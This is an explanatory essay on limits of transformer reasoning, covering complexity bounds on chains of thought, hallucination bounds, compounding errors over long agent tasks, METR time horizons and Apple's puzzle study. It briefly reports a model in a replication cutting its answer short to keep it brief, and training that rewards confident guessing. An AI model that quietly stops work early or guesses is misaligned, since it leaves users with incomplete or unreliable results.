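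Some hard problems in this model need a shorter chain. When the task is to follow references from one list entry to another, the number of tokens needed depends on how many references there are to follow, not on the length of the list.

The bounds don't depend on any unproved conjecture, but they do assume the fixed channel. The first problem, deciding whether ones are in the majority, shows how much that assumption matters. A single threshold gate can solve it, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not rule out a transformer solving it in one forward pass, with no reasoning tokens. The two results differ because a count of up to *n* ones takes about log *n* bits, which fit into numbers whose precision grows with the input but not into a channel of fixed size. The fixed channel may be closer to how current models behave. When Tomlinson and colleagues gave these problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2,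 its chains of thought grew roughly in proportion to the input, and performance fell substantially when the reasoning budget was too low.

Their paper also describes a more general way to derive minimum lengths. If every method for a problem takes at least *t* steps, and one forward pass takes about *n*² steps, then a chain needs at least about *t*/*n*² tokens. With a shorter chain, running the transformer would solve the problem in fewer than *t* steps. Theorists have proved almost no useful lower bounds on time for specific problems, so this approach mostly yields conditional results.

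The best known of these concerns P and NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in such time. NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route, are at least as hard as everything in NP. Unless P equals NP, the chains of thought needed for the worst inputs of an NP-hard problem grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

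### The Sikkas' doubts about reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka gave two reasons for thinking that their limit also applies to reasoning models. One is that each reasoning step still comes from a bounded forward pass, and a single step may need more computation than the pass can supply. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that a model can divide such a step into smaller ones, because any computation can be broken into the steps of a Turing machine, each of which fits into one forward pass. The objection works only if something prevents the model from dividing the step, such as an instruction to answer at once.

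Their other reason, that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, is much stronger. Held and Karp's method takes 4 × 10⁸ steps to find the shortest route through 20 cities. Writing one token per step would take 46 days at 100 tokens a second, and the chain would be hundreds of times longer than the million tokens that Sikka and Sikka mention as a model's reading limit. No training could make that practical. But a token budget depends on money, hardware and how long people will wait, and it can rise from one year to the next. It also limits only the steps the model writes out itself, not those of a program it runs.

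### Inputs of any length

Merrill and Sabharwal's results don't show that one fixed network could handle inputs of every length, because the precision they assume grows with the length of the text. A real model uses the same number of bits regardless of input length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision must eventually fail as inputs get longer, even with a chain of thought.

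A transformer that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits is not Turing complete, which means that it cannot carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. For example, to compute the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, it would have to distinguish infinitely many inputs, because every additional "+1" changes the answer. But with a fixed number of digits, the numbers that encode a token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Past some length, the transformer can no longer distinguish all the sums.

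Qiao and colleagues also proved a limit on transformers with unlimited precision. Changing one token other than the last in a text of length *n* can change the network's output by at most *C*·(ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers and *C* depends on the network. This bound approaches zero as *n* grows. Since changing one digit in an arithmetic problem changes the answer, a network that has to prefer the right token by some fixed margin must fail at arithmetic on sufficiently long inputs.

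With 126 layers, "sufficiently long" means more than about 10⁵⁴ tokens, because the bound keeps rising until *n* reaches that length and only then starts to fall. Real models do have trouble with long documents, but this formula can't explain why. It is still an open question whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete when no such margin is required.

Adding a memory changes what transformers can compute. Qiao and colleagues define an agent with one transformer that decides what to do next, another that does it, a memory that can grow, and simple tools that pass text between them. They prove that for any Turing machine, some agent of this kind reproduces it exactly. The agent carries out one step of the machine per cycle and needs at most *t* + 1 cycles for a machine that takes *t* steps. The precision that the transformers need depends on the machine's table of rules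 and not on the length of the input, because they handle only one small step at a time. Since some Turing machines can run any program given as input, a single agent of this kind could in principle run any program.

People are in much the same position. Nobody can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in their head, but anyone with enough paper, patience and care can do it using long multiplication.

### An algorithm that exists and one that a model has learned

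To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. Each model solved them in a single reply and also as an agent that chose one operation at a time, calculated it and wrote the result back to memory. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. But GLM-4.5-Air, the model with the largest gain, still got 216 of the 1,300 expressions wrong as an agent, compared with 352 in single replies. The agent chose the wrong operation or miscalculated in 126 of its failures, and in the other 90 its output was cut off or had the wrong format. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better than single replies, or did worse, because each additional step was another chance to fail.

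The agent in the theorem makes no such mistakes, because Qiao and colleagues chose its weights to reproduce the machine exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about chains of thought also shows that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them by adjusting billions of numbers to fit examples, and it may settle on weights that work for the lengths in the training data but fail on longer ones. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single trained transformer has zero probability of being right at every length if randomness in training spreads the weights smoothly over a continuous range and the model has only a limited number of ways to write out its reasoning. Such a model could still be right on every input that anyone ever gives it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gives a more hopeful result, a proof that a transformer can learn to reason in steps when training rewards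 only the outcome, provided that it gets the right data.

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the most ambitious argument about learning. They accept that a computer could in principle think like a person, but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build such a computer by machine learning. They imagine an engineer who can draw examples of how people behave in different situations and wants a program of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. They show that an efficient method guaranteed to find such a program would also solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which most complexity theorists think is impossible, even for methods that make random choices.

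The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof requires the learning method to work for any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns constructed to encode NP-hard problems. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and nobody has shown that it is a hard one. Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired easily, because a repair would have to define "human-like" exactly and take into account the particular learning system, since every such system learns some patterns much more easily than others.

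Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. Applied to photographs of cats and dogs instead of human behaviour, the same reasoning would imply that no feasible method can learn to tell them apart better than chance, but ordinary image classifiers have done so for years. Like the Sikka theorem, the argument applies a true statement about the worst case to a case that nobody has shown to be the worst. A theorem that human work in particular is hard to learn would be important, but it would need facts about that work that no one has yet put into mathematical form.

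### The conjectures after autumn 2026

Several of these limits depend on unproved conjectures, so it matters that AI systems settled a number of famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist who followed the results daily, describes many of them in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and other posts from those weeks.

Some beliefs about computational hardness have turned out to be false. Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, found an algorithm that decides in about *n*^1.9992 steps whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. This disproved a decades-old conjecture that the exponent could not fall below 2, although *n*^1.9992 is less than 1% smaller than *n*^2 for a list of 100,000 numbers.

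The exponential time hypothesis also turned out to be false. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had disproved it. One can therefore no longer use the hypothesis to argue that 3-SAT requires exponentially long chains of thought. But the new algorithm still takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps, which is far too slow for large worst-case inputs.

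OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is NP-hard. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* covers proofs from November that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. It also covers OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, Sikka and Sikka's example, is exactly 2.25, well below the cubic growth that their theorem assumes.

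None of this changes the theorems about transformers. The limits on composing lookups, the hierarchy for chains of thought and the Turing completeness of agents do not depend on these conjectures. No one had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ by January 2026, and no proof appears to have followed. P versus NP also remains open, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, published in December. Root.cz reports, however, that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. Such a proof would make the result about long chains for NP-hard problems unconditional, but the limit it established would apply equally to every other computer.

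### A wall or a price

Some calculations have too many dependent steps for a single forward pass. If the standard conjectures are right, no amount of training will let a network of fixed depth do them in one pass for every input length. For a model that can write out its reasoning, or an agent with a memory, the theorems instead limit how few steps the calculations can take.

A model that does every step of a calculation itself can use far more computation than an ordinary program would. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small by current standards, performs about 6.4 billion operations for each token, so a step that takes an ordinary processor very few operations takes the model billions. An agent that hands the calculation to a program needs roughly as much computation for it as anyone else would, but none of these theorems gives the probability that a trained model will write the right program.

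## Must language models make errors, and do errors add up over long tasks?

Two statistical arguments deal more directly with how often a trained model makes errors. The first is that every language model, whatever its design, must sometimes produce falsehoods. The second is that even rare errors ruin long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail.

### A wrong answer for every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the most general proof that language models must make errors. It uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation, which can be pictured as a table with a row for every language model and a column for every question. Each cell holds one model's answer to one question. The proof defines the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's, and so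 on down the diagonal. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers in all the earlier rows, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. More training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row.

Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, so a wrong sum counts as much as an invented court case. Their proof defines the correct answers by an artificial rule, constructed to contradict the models in the table. In effect, they prove that no procedure can learn, from examples alone, every rule that a computer could follow. The same limit applies to any human learner whom a computer could simulate, and no job requires learning every conceivable rule.

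Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. There are infinitely many multiples of a trillion, yet a shopkeeper may never meet one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as one likes. This is compatible with the diagonal proof because extremely long questions hardly ever come up, and there are only finitely many questions below any given length. (The amount of data required could be absurdly large, so this is a result about what is possible in principle, like the one it answers.)

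Xu and colleagues concede that a model that refuses to answer doesn't hallucinate, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult databases, search engines or other tools, since it has information beyond its training examples. Most agents have such tools. The paper's advice not to let unaided models make safety-critical decisions may well be sensible, but the theorem gives no error rate that would support it.

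### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a rate at which calibrated models must hallucinate. The rate applies to arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule predicts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday and where.

The argument starts from a statistical estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The probability that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the facts in a training text appear only once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new.

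Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make the model calibrated, which means that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. A calibrated model must therefore also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. But its training gives it no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. A person has one birthday and 364 dates that are not their birthday. Nearly all the model's new statements are therefore false, which gives the bound

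hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − error terms.

The error terms are small if the training text is long and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The bound also requires that no unseen fact be much more likely than the others. Without this assumption, according to *Innovation* (2026), one error term grows with the length of the training text until the bound rules nothing out.

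Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published papers, or facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. Much office work consists of applying rules to documents at hand, and an agent with access to a firm's records can look up a customer's birthday instead of recalling it. Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound assumes that the model is calibrated, and training after pretraining can make a model somewhat less calibrated but also less likely to produce falsehoods.

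### Guessing and abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof turns a model that writes statements into one that judges them: it accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and rejects it otherwise. They then consider how often this judge is wrong about a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

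error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration. If the judge can only guess at unfamiliar birthdays, it is wrong half the time, so the model that writes about them is almost always wrong. If the judge recognises almost every spelling mistake, the bound allows the model to spell almost perfectly.

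This minimum applies only to base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Such a program would be too limited to employ, but it shows that hallucination is not inevitable. Abstaining also avoids errors on problems that are computationally too hard, such as breaking a good cipher.

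"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination largely to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday therefore gains 1/365 of a point on average, so training for high scores teaches it to guess. The paper proposes telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, for instance, answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

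OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper, compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini does slightly better on the usual score, the percentage of questions answered correctly. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Declining every question would score zero, so by that standard even the newer model guessed too often.

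In the same post, OpenAI writes that "Accuracy will never reach 100%" because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It adds that hallucinations are *not* inevitable, because a model can abstain. The German news site heise repeated the accuracy claim in its report *OpenAI Paper*, under a headline that called hallucinations apparently unavoidable. But the claim doesn't imply a minimum rate of false statements. It also doesn't imply a gap between agents and people, because human experts can't reach 100% on unanswerable questions either.

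An agent can avoid errors by abstaining, but someone else then has to do the tasks it declines. Full automation would require an agent that abstains no more often than a competent person would.

### Multiplying small errors

A model that rarely errs may still err too often for long tasks. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that if each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer off course, the probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. Engineers who build agents often apply the same reasoning to steps, such as searches, edits and commands. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

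| Success per step | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

To complete 1,000 steps with 99% probability, an agent could afford only about one error in 100,000 steps.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that any error makes the whole task fail and that the agent never corrects one. Correction alone can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 99% of its errors, perhaps because a program crashes or a total doesn't add up. Then only one step in 10,000 is left with an uncorrected error, and the probability of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 90.5%.

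Many errors also do no harm, such as a search that finds nothing or a clumsy remark in a chain of thought. This is a particular problem for LeCun's version of the argument, because models regularly reach correct answers after writing thousands of tokens, including false starts.

Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half would still average 99% accuracy per step. But it would complete 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if every step had the same independent 1% chance of error, and 50% of 1,000-step tasks rather than almost none. Dependence between errors can also lower the success rate, since an agent that has made one mistake may build on it. The actual success rate can therefore be higher or lower than *p*ⁿ, and estimating it requires evidence of how real agents fail.

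### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, did this with METR's data. Instead of counting steps, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by how long they take a human. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is the same however far it has come. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% time horizon, *T*₅₀, then plays the part of a half-life. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is

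*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts every other horizon from *T*₅₀. Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a required probability *p* and taking logarithms gives

*t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*).

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, it should complete 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, assuming that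 horizons doubled every seven months, as METR reported at the time. If horizons double twice as fast, the delay is half as long.

The best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

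A good fit for tasks of middling length is weak evidence for a mechanism, though. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles to fit both Ord's exponential curve and METR's logistic curve. The two curves give similar model rankings and similar horizons. They differ mainly for very short and very long tasks, where there is little data.

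### What a flatter curve suggests

The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, fits newer AI models less well. The table compares METR's 80% horizons with those the half-life model predicts from the 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, constant hazard | METR's 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
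| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | just over 1 h | nearly 4 h | about 0.1 |
| Mythos preview (May 2026) | 16 h or more | 3 h 6 min | 5 h or more | at most 0.19 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper, already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is more than ten times shorter. Its success rate falls more gradually with task length than a half-life predicts, so it does better than predicted on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

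Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he adopted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, *k*, to the curve:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger for humans.

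However, METR's curve can't show this, because it compares different tasks rather than following an agent through a single task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but high in some tasks and low in others. The agent fails most of the hard tasks and completes most of the easy ones, whatever their length, so the combined curve is flat even though the hazard never falls within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a mixture can produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 and the Mythos preview meet this condition. In a simulation with a constant hazard within each task, fitting one curve to all the tasks gave a *k* of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

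Running the same agent several times on each task helps to separate the explanations. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If the tasks are all equally hard, two runs should both succeed on 25% of them, but if the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs should succeed on 50%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed half its runs on the mixed tasks, two runs on the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of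 cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao used these repeated runs to estimate the hazard within tasks and found no model whose hazard clearly falls. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, it seems to rise. That could mean that errors compound, or only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. The result also depends on assumptions that Zhao can't test with the data, and in METR's newer data it disappears when Zhao includes only tasks that people were timed on.

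*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure accelerates, with performance collapsing within as few as 16 steps when agents direct themselves. For standard tests, however, it projects much higher success rates than *p*ⁿ would give. With an average reliability of 61% per step, it projects 42% success after 8 steps and 24% after 100, compared with 2% and practically zero under *p*ⁿ.

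The repeated runs are the most useful evidence here because many of the failures happen every time. This suggests that the agent lacks a skill or information the task requires, whereas the *p*ⁿ argument assumes that failures are random and will eventually occur on any long task. Trying again won't help with tasks the agent always fails, but a firm that can find out which tasks an agent handles well may get far better than 50% reliability from it on long work of that kind.

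### How METR's curve affects the 80% figure

Part of the gap between the two horizons may come from METR's method. In a research note from March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry explains that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting these failures makes the curve flatter everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

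Barry measured this effect by pretending that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the model's real ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.3, almost exactly the ratio expected under a constant hazard. A single curve might not produce both corrections, but the finding that this model's curve is unusually flat is clearly not secure.

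Errors in the human times push in the same direction. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, though he is very unsure of both numbers. The sample of tasks adds more uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

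Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Within that range, a small improvement in ability can therefore change an 80% horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis and Barry's both made better predictions on unseen tasks when all models had equally steep curves, which would make the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons the same for every model.

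These choices matter even more at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, but Ord's revised curve with *k* = 0.6 implies only 37 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve and the revised one fit the data about equally well, yet can differ by a factor of 20 at this level. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A firm that needs 99% reliability would have to run the agent many times on its own tasks and count the failures.

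## What happens in controlled tests when tasks get longer or more complex?

METR's tasks differ in much more than length, so we can't tell from its data how much length alone causes agents to fail. Several teams have studied this with puzzles and arithmetic, where they can make a task longer without changing what kind of task it is. They can also check every step to find where a model went wrong.

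### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplication problems, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a puzzle about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. On all three kinds of task, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

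Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved almost all new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones. Training it to write out its working didn't change this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

Many of the wrong answers were partly right. The last digit of 437 × 269 depends only on 7 × 9, for example, so a model can get it right without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of each problem to similar parts of their training data instead of applying a general method. These experiments are good evidence about the models of that time, but they didn't test models that developers have since trained to write long chains of thought by rewarding correct results.

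### The collapse in Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested models of this newer kind, known as reasoning models, on four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may be moved at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

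The models had to list every move without using tools. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or slightly better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model scored at or near zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

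As the puzzles got larger, the models' chains of thought grew longer until accuracy was about to collapse, then became shorter, even though most of the token budget was unused. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Part of the suddenness comes from counting disks instead of moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success if every move is equally likely to go wrong. Even a small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden drop in success as disks are added. A model that got 99.3% of moves right would solve five disks 80% of the time, eight disks 17% of the time and ten disks less than 0.1% of the time.

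It can't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. It did far worse on River Crossing, in which actors and their talent agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, but the model typically made a mistake by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained little of this puzzle because the web has few worked examples of it.

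### Token limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. One of its objections is that long solutions don't fit within the models' token budget. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the twelve-disk solution but not the thirteen-disk one. Apple's team has since dropped towers of more than twelve disks. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen concedes, when the solution still fit easily within the budget.

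Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain some of the drop in effort, but not the wrong moves, because stopping after 50 correct moves is different from making an illegal move at move 50.

Critics also correctly objected that the original study counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The revised version leaves these puzzles out, which changes little because the models were already failing at three pairs.

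Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the fifteen-disk tower, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study reasoning, and compare a model using tools to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair reason to ban programs from their experiment, but it doesn't apply to automation, since employers want correct results and don't mind who or what produces them.

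They also ask how a model that can't carry out a long sequence of steps could write complex code. For this puzzle, the program is only a few lines long, so the model has far fewer chances to make a mistake than when it lists 32,767 moves. However, textbook programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so Lawsen's test is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems.

Two of the extra experiments in Apple's revised paper are less convincing than they appear. One removed randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. But if the most probable next token is wrong, a model without randomness makes the same mistake every time. The other gave models an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and they again did no better. That algorithm was a search by trial and error, so it didn't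 specify which moves to make. Only the Tower of Hanoi result shows models failing to carry out a method that specifies every move.

In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) take a position close to Apple's. They argue that more training data alone can't solve the problem, because someone can always construct a task that needs more steps than any example in the data. But there are also always longer multiplication problems than the ones children learn from. The argument shows that a learner has to go beyond its examples, and it doesn't show whether a transformer can do so. Samiei and colleagues expect models with external memory and tools to cope better with added complexity.

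Nobody appears to have rerun Apple's full set of puzzles on the leading models of 2026, so we can't assume that those models fail at the same sizes. *LEAD* (2026) uses two of those puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in a better-designed test. It gives models the optimal strategy for both and requires them to write down the position after each move, which separates poor move choices from mistakes in tracking the pieces.

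### How small gains lengthen tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that Apple's team mistook poor execution for poor reasoning. The models evidently had a correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before they made a mistake.

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody corrects errors, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is

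*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

This is the *p*ⁿ argument solved for *n*, the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% the number rises to 693, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the task that the model has an even chance of completing ten times longer.

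Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that it measures execution alone. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the task requires no extra knowledge.

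The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically make later turns wrong. To find the cause of the rise, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors, likely because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, even when that pattern is a series of wrong sums.

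Very large models without a chain of thought were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell when it did. Qwen3's reasoning models kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns from the context helped models without reasoning training. Asking models to recheck their earlier work had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

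Sinha and colleagues also looked at notes on failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, followed a similar pattern of mistakes leading to more mistakes. These estimates required subjective judgements, but they suggest that the effect isn't limited to sums.

Finally, they gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. Both models are over 99.9% accurate per step, but GPT-5 can handle a list five times as long.

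The limit of six words comes from what these models had learned, not from the theoretical limits on a forward pass. Circuits of constant depth can add up a list of numbers, so the theorems allow a transformer to do it without a chain of thought.

### A million moves without an error

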